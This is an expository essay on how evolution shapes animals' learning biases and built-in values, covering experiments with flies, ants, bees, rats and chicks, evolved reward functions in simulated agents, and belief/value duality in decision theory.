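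In this example, a fly that treats both cues alike does worse than one with the right bias. It might learn over a long life that colours are unreliable, but not if it has to choose after one or two experiences. Selection should therefore strengthen learning about odour and weaken learning about colour, or the reverse if colour is the reliable cue.

As predicted, where odour had been a reliable sign of quinine and colour had not, the flies' descendants became better at connecting quinine with odour and worse at connecting it with colour. Versace and Vallortigara take the experiment as support for the view that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what it learns easily. The experiment is better evidence on this point than the rat studies, because nobody knows exactly which associations the ancestors of laboratory rats encountered. It also shows that natural selection can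 produce a learning bias in a few dozen generations without creating a new kind of learning, since both groups of flies could still learn about both cues.

### The desert ant and the afternoon bee

In *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, Gallistel (2000) argues that animals have many learning modules rather than a general learning process that evolution could bias. He thinks each module's structure is as specific to its problem as the eye's is to seeing.

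His first example is an ant that searches the Tunisian desert for dead insects. It wanders in all directions, and when it finds something, it runs more or less straight back to a nest hole one millimetre wide that may be 50 metres away. To see how it does this, Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan picked up ants as they turned for home and released them more than half a kilometre away, on ground they had never seen. The ants ran in the direction that would have led home from where they were picked up, to within a degree or two. They ran slightly further than the original distance to the nest, then stopped and began to search. Ants taken as they left the nest, before they had walked anywhere, wandered in circles.

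The ants must keep track of their position as they go, as sailors did before they had satellites. This is path integration. In each short interval *i*, an ant moves at speed *v* for a time *t* in a direction θ, measured from east. Its position relative to the nest is

east = Σ *vᵢtᵢ* cos θ*ᵢ*  north = Σ *vᵢtᵢ* sin θ*ᵢ*

If an ant's winding path from its nest takes it 30 metres east and 40 metres north overall, the nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away to the south-west. To keep track of this, the ant needs only two running totals, one for how far east it has gone and one for how far north. Gallistel counts this as learning because the ant acquires knowledge about where it is, even though it doesn't need to repeat the journey and nothing gets stronger with practice. A theory in which learning means gradually strengthening connections has no obvious way to explain this.

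Path integration also requires a fixed direction, which ants and bees get from the sun. The sun moves during the day, and its course depends on the latitude and the season, so the insects have to learn it. To study how honeybees do this, Fred Dyer and Jeffrey Dickinson raised bees in an incubator and let them forage only in the last four hours of daylight, when the sun was roughly in the west. Then, on a heavily overcast day, they let the bees out in the morning for the first time.

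The bees' dances showed where they took the sun to be. A bee that has found food dances on the comb, and the angle of its dance from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. If the food is due south and the bee dances 90 degrees to the left of vertical, it is treating the sun as due west. That morning the bees, which had only ever seen the sun in the west, danced as if it were in the east. They did so until about noon, when their dances quickly shifted by 180 degrees to match a sun in the west. If they had been extending the movement they had seen in the afternoons, their dances would have changed steadily.

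Gallistel concludes that bees start with a rough built-in description of the sun's course, east in the morning and west in the afternoon, and adjust it to fit what they see. A bee can therefore learn the whole course after seeing a small part of it, which a learner without the built-in description could not do from the same data.

These two cases show that specialised learning exists, but an animal could have a general learning process as well as a path integrator. Gallistel finds that as strange as the body having a general-purpose organ for whatever the heart, liver and lungs do not do. He therefore also addresses conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone predicts food or that pressing a lever produces it. Most psychologists had treated conditioning as the purest form of general learning. In older theories, each pairing of tone and food strengthens a connection between them. But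 animals also learn when food comes only in the tone's absence, so pairing is not necessary. Timing is another problem for these theories, because pigeons need more rewards to learn about a signal if the food comes longer after it, but not if the time between trials increases in the same proportion.

Gallistel infers that conditioning is also a specialised mechanism, for working out which events predict which others, and when. This may well be a better account of conditioning than the older one. It supports less well his larger claim that animals learn by many specialised processes, because animals need to know what predicts what whether they are looking for food, avoiding predators or finding a mate. A mechanism that does this for sounds, lights and smells alike is domain-general in the ordinary sense, even if it has a definite job and structure.

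### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail, who favoured a general process, described conditioning in a similar way. He argued that every animal lives in a world of causes and effects, so a process that detects causal links would be useful in every habitat. After reviewing decades of comparisons between species, he proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He offered this as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until evidence overturns it. He thought people are more intelligent because they alone can acquire language.

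Macphail defined intelligence as a general ability to solve problems. Songbirds can learn songs and many other birds can't, but if the two groups do equally well on everything else, he would not count song learning as part of their general ability. He also maintained that studying animals in their natural surroundings can't show whether an ability is general or specialised. An efficient forager may have a mechanism that works only for foraging, or it may be applying a general ability to food. The way to find out is to give it problems that its ancestors never had.

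Animals learn to solve such problems, and distantly related species show many of the same patterns when they do. A defender of specialisation can reply that general ability is a by-product of devices that evolved for particular tasks. Macphail answers that different devices in different species would be unlikely to produce the same by-product.

Macphail defends the null hypothesis against apparent differences in intelligence by arguing that an animal can fail a test because it isn't hungry enough, can't see the stimuli well or has the wrong kind of body. In one of his examples, rats that had been running for 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had never had more than 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 didn't slow down. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats learn to expect a reward and fish don't.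 But he later found that goldfish connect a colour with the angle of a line shown on it, which is the kind of link between stimuli he had thought fish couldn't form. Rats also don't slow down in this way for every type of reward.

Another of Macphail's cases involved pigeons in a radial maze, where an animal has to visit several arms for food without returning to those it has already emptied. In a 1981 experiment, pigeons did much worse than rats, and the researchers put this down to poor memory for places. Four years later, another team made small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the earlier rats.

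Macphail's caution was justified in these cases, but it also makes his hypothesis very hard to refute. Whenever an animal fails a test, someone can propose another condition under which it might have succeeded. He recommends repeating a test while varying hunger, reward and other conditions one at a time, but admits that researchers have rarely done so. His hypothesis has survived partly because few people have done the work that could overturn it. Failing to show a difference between species is also weaker evidence than showing that they are the same.

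Food-storing birds looked like the best candidates for specialised memory. Some species hide thousands of seeds and have to find them again, and their hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, is larger than in birds that don't store food. *The evolution of intelligence* (Macphail and Bolhuis, 2001) reviews the experiments and finds that storing birds were not consistently better at spatial tasks, and that they had no greater advantage when they had to remember more places or remember them for longer. The review offers no convincing explanation for the larger hippocampus, so the question remains open, but the behaviour supports specialised memory less than the anatomy had suggested.

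Macphail thought that even well-established biases, like those of Garcia's rats, would only add to the general mechanisms. He complained in 1987 that theories of biological constraints made few specific predictions and that nobody had convincingly related the biases to the way animals live. The fruit fly experiment has since answered part of this complaint. His main point still holds, because learning a biased association may be ordinary associative learning. The bias changed which events the one-day-old pups could connect, but the events still had to be paired. The pups avoided a taste only when illness followed it closely, as general theory would expect.

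Domjan's history helps explain why the general theory of learning survived. Theorists could treat learning across delays of several hours as an exception specific to taste and illness. They found selective associations harder to dismiss, but most major reviews of conditioning hardly mentioned them. Domjan also points out that a biologist studying rats in the wild would have had no reason to compare poison with shock, since avoiding bad food and escaping predators are different problems. Only researchers who expected the laws of learning to be general would have put both in one experiment.

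Timberlake questions whether the standard laboratory tasks were as arbitrary as their designers believed. Willard Small got the idea for the rat maze around 1900, after seeing the passages rodents had made under the floor of a beach house he helped repair. Pigeons peck at small things to eat, and researchers trained them to peck at small discs for grain. Edward Thorndike rewarded cats for hooking and pulling at strings and latches, much as they do with prey. If experimenters kept the tasks that their animals learned well, some of the apparent generality of learning may come from a good match between task and species. This weakens Macphail's argument from unnatural problems, though it doesn't explain why such different species show many of the same effects once they are learning.

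The psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends the general-process view to people. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children acquire imitation, the ability to understand other minds and even language from the people around them, through learning processes that other animals share. She disagrees with Macphail, who attributed language to a device that only humans inherit. But she thinks infants do inherit a tendency to attend to faces and voices and a temperament that makes them seek company, and that these biases give general learning the right material.

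### A general factor in animals

If one general process does most of an animal's learning, individuals in which it works well should be good at many things. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern as a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much of the variation between individuals as possible. In humans it accounts for roughly 40 to 50%. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) collected the evidence for such a factor in other animals.

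Mice provide the best evidence. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave them five tasks, which included finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and learning to fear a signal. The general factor accounted for 38% of the variation among 56 mice in one study and 43% among 21 mice in another. To interpret such figures, suppose that *n* tasks all have the same correlation *r* with one another. The first factor then accounts for a share of

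(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

If five tasks are unrelated, the correlation between them (*r*) is 0 and the first factor accounts for 20% of the variance. A share of 38% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, and 43% to about 0.29. So a mouse that is good at one task is only somewhat more likely to be good at another. In another study, which tested 60 mice on a different set of tasks, the first factor accounted for 19.4% of the variance, and the researchers found no evidence of a general factor.

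The results for apes conflict. One team tested 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks and found two factors, neither general. Another tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks, mostly the same ones, and found a general factor that remained stable when 86 of the animals were retested two years later. Burkart and colleagues attribute some of the conflict to statistical choices, such as whether researchers sort the tasks into categories before analysing the scores. Small samples add to the problem. Psychologists needed data from thousands of people to reach a near-consensus about the structure of human intelligence, and researchers cannot test that many chimpanzees.

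The evidence from pigeons is equally fragile. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) gave 22 birds aged one to 18 years four tasks, which tested associative learning, memory, flexibility and reaction time. When they analysed all four tasks, they found two factors. When they left out reaction time, the other three tasks loaded on a single factor. They had a reason to leave it out, since they couldn't separate decision time from movement time, but a general factor that depends on removing one task in four is weak evidence. Researchers also found two factors instead of a general one in song sparrows, although most other birds tested have shown a general factor, as mice do.

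Even a strong general factor would not show that animals learn by a single mechanism. Mice could have three uncorrelated abilities, A, B and C, with one task depending equally on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two tasks would share one ability, so their scores would have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula above, the first factor would account for (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 67%, of the variation. That is more than in any of the mouse studies, even though no ability contributes to all three tasks.

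Abilities that start out separate can also strengthen one another as an animal grows up. A mouse that explores well may have more to remember, and a better memory makes exploring more useful. Burkart and colleagues discuss a model of this kind that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed for humans in 2006. In the model, adults who are good at one ability tend to be good at the others, although no single process causes this.

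The general factor might not measure learning, since a mouse could do well on every task just by being calm, healthy and hungry. Matzel's group checked this by comparing the factor with 21 other measures in 43 mice. Fear, strength, balance and general activity did not explain it. Mice with high scores explored more, but drugs that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving learning. These checks make it more likely that the factor reflects something about cognition, but they don't show whether that is one process or several.

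Finding no general factor would be just as inconclusive, because the factor describes how individuals differ, not how any one of them learns. If every mouse had the same general learning process and it worked equally well in all of them, it would cause no differences between mice and so would not produce a general factor.

### What most of the field now accepts

Most researchers now treat general and specialised learning as compatible. Burkart and colleagues describe the minds of humans and other vertebrates as a mixture of both. They think general learning could evolve only alongside mechanisms that guide it, such as a tendency to attend to certain things or to connect certain pairs of events. They also warn against assuming that every fast, automatic skill is inborn. Chess players learn to see good moves at a glance, and some chimpanzees see a stick as a tool because they grew up among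 others that use tools.

*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) explains how one associative process could produce large differences between species. Natural selection can adjust how quickly an association forms, how long it lasts and which kinds of information an animal associates most easily. A rat and a bee might then learn by much the same process but with very different settings. Garcia's rats fit this account well, and so do the fruit flies, whose settings changed within 40 generations.

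A biased general process does not explain the desert ant's path integration, because adjusting the strength of associations would not make an animal add up distances and directions. Animals therefore seem to need some specialised mechanisms as well as biased general ones. Gallistel would say that they have only specialised mechanisms, while Macphail would reserve the word "intelligence" for what is left when those are set aside. Neither describes an animal that learns without built-in biases, since even Macphail's general process, the closest thing to a neutral learner in this literature, is biased towards finding causes.

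## Which of an animal's built-in biases are values, and why does it have them?

In 1970, Garcia, Kovner and Green compared two reasons a rat might avoid a flavour. When the flavour warned of a shock, rats took 20 to 28 trials to learn to use the warning, and they still drank the same flavour freely in other places. When illness followed the flavour, they rejected it everywhere. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) describes a flavour that comes before shock as a sign, whereas illness causes a "hedonic shift", after which the rat doesn't like the flavour. He writes that the difference shows in how a rat behaves, not in how much it drinks. A rat that tastes a flavour it associates with illness gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor.

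By the working test for goals, the rats that expected a shock had learned a fact. They avoided the flavour only where a shock might follow, so avoiding it was a means to something else, like the robot's trips to a river that leads to food. The rats that had been ill kept avoiding the flavour when their surroundings changed, which suggests that the flavour itself had become bad. They could also have avoided it everywhere as a precaution, without disliking the taste, because a bad drink could make a rat ill anywhere, whereas shocks come from a particular floor. The gaping counts against this explanation, because rats also gape at bitter tastes they have never met before.

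A dislike can also outlast the belief that would justify it. Martin Seligman, who proposed the idea of preparedness, once fell ill hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise. He later worked out that he had caught stomach flu and the sauce was harmless, but he still couldn't stand it.

Neither he nor the rats were born with these dislikes. Rats like saccharin until illness follows it. Their built-in value is a dislike of illness, and they also have a mechanism that transfers this dislike to whatever they have recently tasted. The same mechanism can make them like a taste more. Garcia's team gave sweet water to rats that lacked thiamine, a vitamin, and then injected them with thiamine. The rats drank more of the sweet water afterwards, even when the injection came 30 minutes after the drink.

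### Knowing what a lever gives and wanting it

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine separated knowledge from value in actions that rats learn for food. Their method, outcome devaluation, goes back to an experiment that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without pressing. The researchers then removed the lever and made one kind of pellet unpleasant by injecting the rats with lithium after they ate it. When they put the lever back, it delivered no food. The rats pressed it less if the pellets that now disgusted them were the ones they had earned by pressing.

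No pellets arrived in this last stage, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing that the lever led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever gives this pellet, and that this pellet is no longer worth having. In the expected-utility formula, the lithium had lowered U for the pellet and left P, the rat's belief about the lever, unchanged. An animal acting from habit would have kept pressing. Adams found that rats with much more practice did keep pressing, so an action that starts as a way of getting something can become a habit.

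In a 1991 study, Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a new food in a single session, then made them ill with an injection. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed as much as before, unless they had tasted the food again in the meantime. They seem not to have known that they disliked the food until they tasted it again. In the earlier experiment, the rats had been able to do so during the repeated pairings of pellets with lithium. In 1995, Balleine, Dickinson and Claire Garner gave rats an anti-sickness drug during the second tasting. The drug weakened the tasting's effect on pressing, which suggests that the rats learned the food's new value by feeling sick at its taste.

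Hunger works in a similar way. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and found that, when full, they pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. A rat's built-in values therefore seem to apply to sensations such as nausea and the taste of food when the rat is hungry. The rat learns the value of a particular food, or of the lever that delivers it.

### What a newly hatched chick wants and what it assumes

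Chicks are useful for studying built-in biases because they can walk and feed soon after hatching, and researchers can control everything they see before the test, whereas a rat in a lever experiment has already learned a great deal. Versace and Vallortigara describe several preferences in chicks with no relevant visual experience. The chicks approach a pattern with two spots above and one below, as in a face. They prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves only after something hits it, and points of light that move like the joints of a walking animal to the same figure turning rigidly on the spot. Human newborns have similar preferences, which they show by looking. Aversions can be just as specific. For example, eye-like shapes can make a chicken freeze as if it had met a predator.

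A chick's belief that hidden objects persist is an expectation, and the chick will act on it only if it wants the hidden object. Experimenters therefore take an object the chick has become attached to, hide it behind one of two screens, and see which screen the chick goes to. A chick that walks around the screen to reach the object is using a built-in expectation to satisfy a built-in value, the desire for company.

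We can test whether an attractive thing is also rewarding by requiring the animal to do something new to get it. In 1969, Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported that newly hatched chicks and ducklings learned to step on a pedal that switched on a flashing light, a conspicuous object of the kind young birds imprint on (become attached to and follow). No bird evolved to press pedals, so the light must have been acting as a reward. This establishes a built-in value for one kind of stimulus, but the preference for faces might still be only a tendency to look and approach.

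Fruit flies show that the same signal can have different values for different animals. Male flies release a pheromone that triggers much the same response in the sense organs of both sexes. Females that smell it become more receptive to courtship, while males become more aggressive and stop courting. Versace and Vallortigara trace the difference to the central nervous system, which links the signal to different behaviour in each sex.

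An unlearned bias can also depend on experience. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species at hatching, but only if they have heard their own voices inside the egg. The preference for faces is harder to explain this way, because nothing inside the egg looks like a face.

### Exploring for its own sake

Clark Hull, who thought all mammals obeyed the same laws of learning, held that animals start with a few drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, anything else becomes rewarding only because it has come before the satisfaction of one of these drives. On this view, an animal explores because exploring has led to food.

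*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) collects evidence that animals value exploration for itself, and don't just learn to value it because it leads to rewards such as food. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings other rewards. A learned reward also stops motivating an animal if it no longer leads to the original reward, but the opportunity to explore continues to motivate animals without being paired with food again.

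These results fit the working test well, because the animals overcome obstacles to explore and continue when exploring leads to nothing else they want. Curiosity therefore seems to be a built-in value. Its evolution is puzzling, because natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and curiosity has no direct connection with survival or reproduction.

### Inherited goals in a simulated world

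In 1991, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which creatures inherited their goals and learned how to achieve them. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls that hurt them and carnivores that hunted them. Each had two small neural networks, which received the same information about the creature's surroundings and condition. The action network chose where to move. The evaluation network rated how good the current situation was as a single number, E.

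A creature inherited the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network learned. Its reward at each step was the change in the evaluation:

reward = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

Suppose a creature steps towards a plant and its evaluation, E, rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The action network then becomes more likely to make that move in similar circumstances. If E falls, the move becomes less likely. The creature has no other way of learning what is good, so one that inherits a high evaluation for nearby carnivores will learn to approach them and will probably leave few descendants. Selection can therefore shape the creatures' goals even though it acts only on which of them survive and reproduce.

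Ackley and Littman compared simulated creatures that had both inheritance and learning with others that had one or neither. Populations with both survived longest, but Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and left out details needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times. Each run ended when the population died out or after 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the creatures' neural networks with short lists of if-then rules whose conditions could be partly true. The table gives the average number of steps a population survived.

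| Population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed weights | 905 | not tested |

Evolved neural networks that could not learn did slightly worse than creatures that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. The runs may have been too short for selection to find good behaviour. Among creatures that could learn, those that also evolved lasted 61 steps (6%) longer with neural networks and 128 steps (11%) longer with rule lists.

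These gains are real but modest, and they don't all come from inherited goals. The creatures also inherited initial habits, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In this world, a better inductive bias made a larger difference than evolved values did. Rule-list creatures that learned without evolving outlived neural-network creatures that both learned and evolved.

Inherited values and inherited habits can also replace each other over time. In one of Ackley and Littman's longer runs, selection at first preserved the genes that made creatures evaluate plants favourably. After roughly 600,000 steps, it was preserving the genes that made them approach plants from birth. The evaluation genes had begun to drift, since creatures that already approached food had less need to learn that it was good.

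Choosing what to reward is difficult even for a designer who knows the rules of the world. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a simulation in which creatures decided when to mate. When they were rewarded only for gaining energy, they learned to lose interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers solved the problem by adding a separate reward for mating that was always positive.

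### The optimal reward problem

Energy was a poor substitute for reproductive success, so one might expect selection to do best by rewarding reproductive success itself. Singh and colleagues show why this may fail. They treat the choice of reward as a problem with a definite solution. Take an agent with a fixed learning method, set of senses and lifespan, and a range of worlds it might be born into. The best reward *r*\* is the one that maximises

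Σ P(world) × average fitness of the agent when it learns with reward *r* in that world

To test a candidate reward, we place an agent in a world, let it spend its life learning to obtain that reward, and then measure its fitness, for example by counting its offspring. The reward it collected doesn't count towards the score. We repeat this in many worlds and keep the candidate with the highest average fitness. Evolution searches for a reward that works across many worlds, and within each world the agent searches for behaviour that earns that reward.

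Rewarding fitness directly is one of the candidate rewards, so the best candidate can't do worse. Experiments can test whether it does better. In one simulation, a bird lives on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

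The bird plans well, but its model of the world has a flaw. It can't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal, and it expects worms where it has found them before. A bird whose only reward was for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in its lifetime. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward the researchers found produced 409, and most of its weight was on novelty:

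reward = 0.147 × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. The bird gets no novelty reward for repeating an action it took one step ago, and about 0.89 (0.989 × 0.9) for one it last took ten steps ago. This curiosity made up for the missing memory by keeping the bird moving from corridor to corridor.

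In another simulation, food appeared in two boxes, but only in the second half of each agent's life. Of the 54,000 rewards the researchers tried, the best one made hunger slightly less unpleasant when the agent had just opened a box. Agents with this reward spent their early life opening the empty boxes, which looks much like play, and they knew the way to both boxes by the time food appeared.

The researchers chose which features a reward could use, and included novelty because they expected exploration to help. Their experiments show that a reward for something other than fitness can produce far more fitness than a reward for fitness itself, but they don't show how often natural selection would find such a reward.

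### What happens when the learner is less limited

If built-in values compensate for a learner's limits, they should matter less as those limits disappear. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) by varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan. This time the bird could see the worm, but from the worst position it needed to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal.

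With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. When it planned eight or more steps ahead, rewarding only eating was optimal. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. The researchers expect the same pattern for other limits, and they conjecture that a designer gains less from giving an agent goals different from the designer's own as agents become less limited.

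They also compared the bird that couldn't see the worm with one that kept track of where it had looked. Curiosity had been a good substitute for memory, but memory worked better. Over runs of 200,000 steps, the forgetful bird with the best reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, and the bird with the better memory ate about 115.

Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, two economists whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. If a person fully understood how the world worked, a desire for as many descendants as possible would lead to more descendants than desires for food and sex would. People don't have that understanding, so wanting things that usually lead to descendants gives them an advantage.

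This weakens one argument for built-in values in very capable learners. Animals are capable and have many built-in values, but they may have at least some of them because they are limited, so a more capable learner might need fewer. It would still need at least one value before it did anything in particular. The bird with unlimited foresight had a reward for eating, and when Sorg and colleagues set all rewards to zero, birds of this kind acted at random. However, planning eight steps ahead doesn't require that the value be eating.

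Every real learner has limits, though, and how much those limits matter depends on the task. Planning eight steps ahead is enough in a world of nine squares, but would not be enough in a forest. Capable learners that take on harder problems could therefore keep benefiting from values that guide them towards useful experience.

Such values need not favour one final goal over another. In two further simulations, Sorg and colleagues found that the best rewards encouraged the agent to try actions it had rarely tried and to avoid places it couldn't predict. A reward tuned for one simulation did nearly as well in the other. The same preference for trying new actions could help a robot whose goal is to count clouds and one whose goal is to find fruit.

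However, a permanent helper value can become a drawback. A bird that has learned exactly where to find food may still leave it to explore. AI researchers can avoid this problem with a shaping reward, an extra reward designed not to change which behaviour is best in the long run. Eric Wiewiora proved that adding one has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Experience eventually corrects those estimates, so a shaping reward acts more like a built-in expectation than a built-in value. It would not have helped the forgetful bird, which needed to keep exploring for its whole life.

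### How a genome could specify a value

Selection can favour a reward for novelty, nausea or mating only if genes can build something that detects these things. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that genes can't do this for many human values. His example is the fear of death. People learn what death is, and the brain cells that come to represent it probably differ in location from brain to brain. Genes are fixed before birth, so they can't specify where those cells will be, or build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Turner compares this with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees but doesn't know, before training, how the AI will represent them.

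He thinks the same applies to thoughts about family, status, cheating on a partner or seeking power. But the genome can connect a circuit to the senses, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. It could build a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. This allows biases like the chick's response to two spots above a third.

Turner argues that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently from those of sighted people, in response to the objection that concepts develop in a regular order and so end up in roughly the same places in everyone. A circuit that detected the concept of a person by its location in sighted people's brains would miss it in someone born blind, yet blind people care about others too. He concedes that evolution might have found some other method, but across revisions of the essay, his estimate of the probability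 that it did so for several interesting kinds of thought has never exceeded about 8%.

Some replies under the essay describe how genes could influence learned concepts without locating them. One commenter points out that organisms regulated their energy, temperature and chemistry long before they had complex brains. Evolution could connect the newer learning machinery to these older systems, so that hunger feels bad and the animal learns what relieves it. This fits Balleine's rats, which had to learn how much a food was worth to them when they were full. It explains less about love for one's family, as another commenter observes, though relatives are usually near enough to see, hear and smell.

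Another reply is that the genome supplies a crude detector that is right often enough at one stage of life. While the detector is active, the brain learns a better representation of whatever triggers it, and this representation then takes over. Imprinting seems to work this way. Versace and Vallortigara describe one mechanism that draws young birds to the general features of a caregiver and another that learns what a specific individual looks like.

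The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes has developed a more detailed account. He divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex and by his estimate makes up about 96% of the human brain, and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes build directly. The steering system has its own simple access to the senses, so it might detect something small that scuttles and make a child flinch. Part of the learning system is trained to predict such reactions from the cortex's current activity. Soon the thought of a spider is enough to make it predict a flinch, and the steering system responds to that prediction with fear. In this way, genes can attach a value to a learned concept without specifying where in the brain that concept is stored.

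Turner and Byrnes disagree less than the title of Turner's essay suggests. Both think the cortex learns its concepts largely from scratch and that genes influence those concepts indirectly. They differ mostly on how much specific machinery the genome provides. Byrnes allows for many separate innate drives, including social ones, whereas Turner expects relatively simple circuits and attributes more to learning.

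The lever experiments offer some support for the view they share. After the rats had been ill, their built-in response to nausea did not change the value of the food they remembered until they tasted it again. If innate machinery could directly change the value of a learned concept, the rats should not have needed to taste the food again.

The heritability of values is weaker evidence that genes specify them than it may appear. Twin studies find that people's values are partly heritable, and some critics take this as evidence that genes specify those values. Turner replies that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, although our ancestors are unlikely to have been selected for skill at algebra. Genes can make people differ by changing how they learn, and can also change what is rewarding at different ages. A reply under *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's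 position from behaviour genetics, gives the rise in sex drive at puberty as an example of a reward that changes through development rather than learning.

Some apparent values may be learning biases. A commenter on Turner's essay reports that psychologists once thought people had a built-in fear of snakes and spiders, but that newer research points to a tendency to notice their shapes. People who notice snakes more readily have more chances to learn to fear them. On that account, the inherited tendency is more like the rat's readiness to blame illness on its last meal than its dislike of being ill.

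When a built-in value relies on a crude detector, the animal's goal depends on what it meets. A gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which in the wild is nearly always its mother. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz hatched goslings that saw him first, and they followed him instead.

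## Can a goal be told apart from a belief?

The same behaviour often fits several combinations of belief and value. The goslings that followed Konrad Lorenz may have valued being near him, or they may have valued only warmth and safety and expected to find both beside the first large thing they saw move. Sorting an animal's biases into expectations and values assumes that we can choose between such accounts.

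### Two robots that always agree

Suppose the fruit-eating robot can take one of two trips. Act A takes it to a valley, where it will find ten pieces of fruit if the trees have ripened (World 1) and none if they haven't (World 2). Act B takes it to a hill, where it will find six pieces in either world. The robot thinks the two worlds are equally likely and values each piece of fruit at 1. A has an expected utility of 5 and B has 6, so the robot chooses B.

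The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, following Abram Demski, points out that two agents with different beliefs and different values can make exactly the same choices, which she calls belief/value duality. For example, a sceptical robot might give World 1 a probability of only 0.25 and value a piece of fruit at 2 in World 1 and at two-thirds in World 2.

| Robot | Probability of World 1, World 2 | Value of A in each | Value of B in each | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
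|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds | 0.5, 0.5 | 10, 0 | 6, 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Sceptical | 0.25, 0.75 | 20, 0 | 12, 4 | 5 | 6 |

To build the sceptical robot, we choose new probabilities P′ and then adjust each utility to compensate:

U′(act, world) = U(act, world) × P(world) / P′(world)

If we halve the probability of World 1, the formula doubles the value of everything that happens there. This keeps the total the same for every trip, so offering the robots more trips wouldn't reveal a difference.

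Evidence doesn't separate the two robots either. Suppose both smell ripe fruit on the wind, which has a probability of 0.8 in World 1 and 0.2 in World 2. Each robot multiplies its probabilities by these likelihoods. For the even-odds robot, A now scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, and B scores (0.5 × 0.8 × 6) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 6) = 3. For the sceptical robot, A scores 0.25 × 0.8 × 20 = 4, and B scores (0.25 × 0.8 × 12) + (0.75 × 0.2 × 4) = 3. Both switch to A. Dividing each robot's scores by the probability it gave to the smell would turn them into expected utilities without changing which act scores higher. The robots will keep choosing the same act as long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each world.

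The difference matters when someone copies the values without the beliefs. Suppose an engineer put the sceptical robot's values into a machine that thought the worlds equally likely. A would score 10 and B 8, so the machine would drive to the valley, although both robots would have gone to the hill. Anyone building an AI to serve a person's values could make the same mistake.

Taylor adds that we could describe all agents as having the same utility function and attribute every difference between them to their beliefs about which acts produce utility. She uses the duality as one argument against strong orthogonality.

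### What choices leave open

The sceptical robot's values look odd because six pieces of fruit are worth 12 in one world and 4 in the other. We can rule that robot out if we require utility to depend only on the outcome, which here is the amount of fruit. Decision theorists usually make this assumption when they infer people's beliefs from their bets. But Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that choices can't test the assumption, because they identify a probability and a utility only as a pair. Both of our robots would satisfy all the usual axioms of rational choice.

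Baccelli illustrates this with a currency example adapted from Schervish and colleagues (1990), to which we add numbers. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it rains and winning 100 dollars if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the chance of rain is one half. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if it rains and only half a euro if it doesn't. She is then indifferent between 100 euros in the rain and 50 in the dry. If a euro is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the chance of rain is one third. We can't tell from her choices which currency to treat as having a fixed value.

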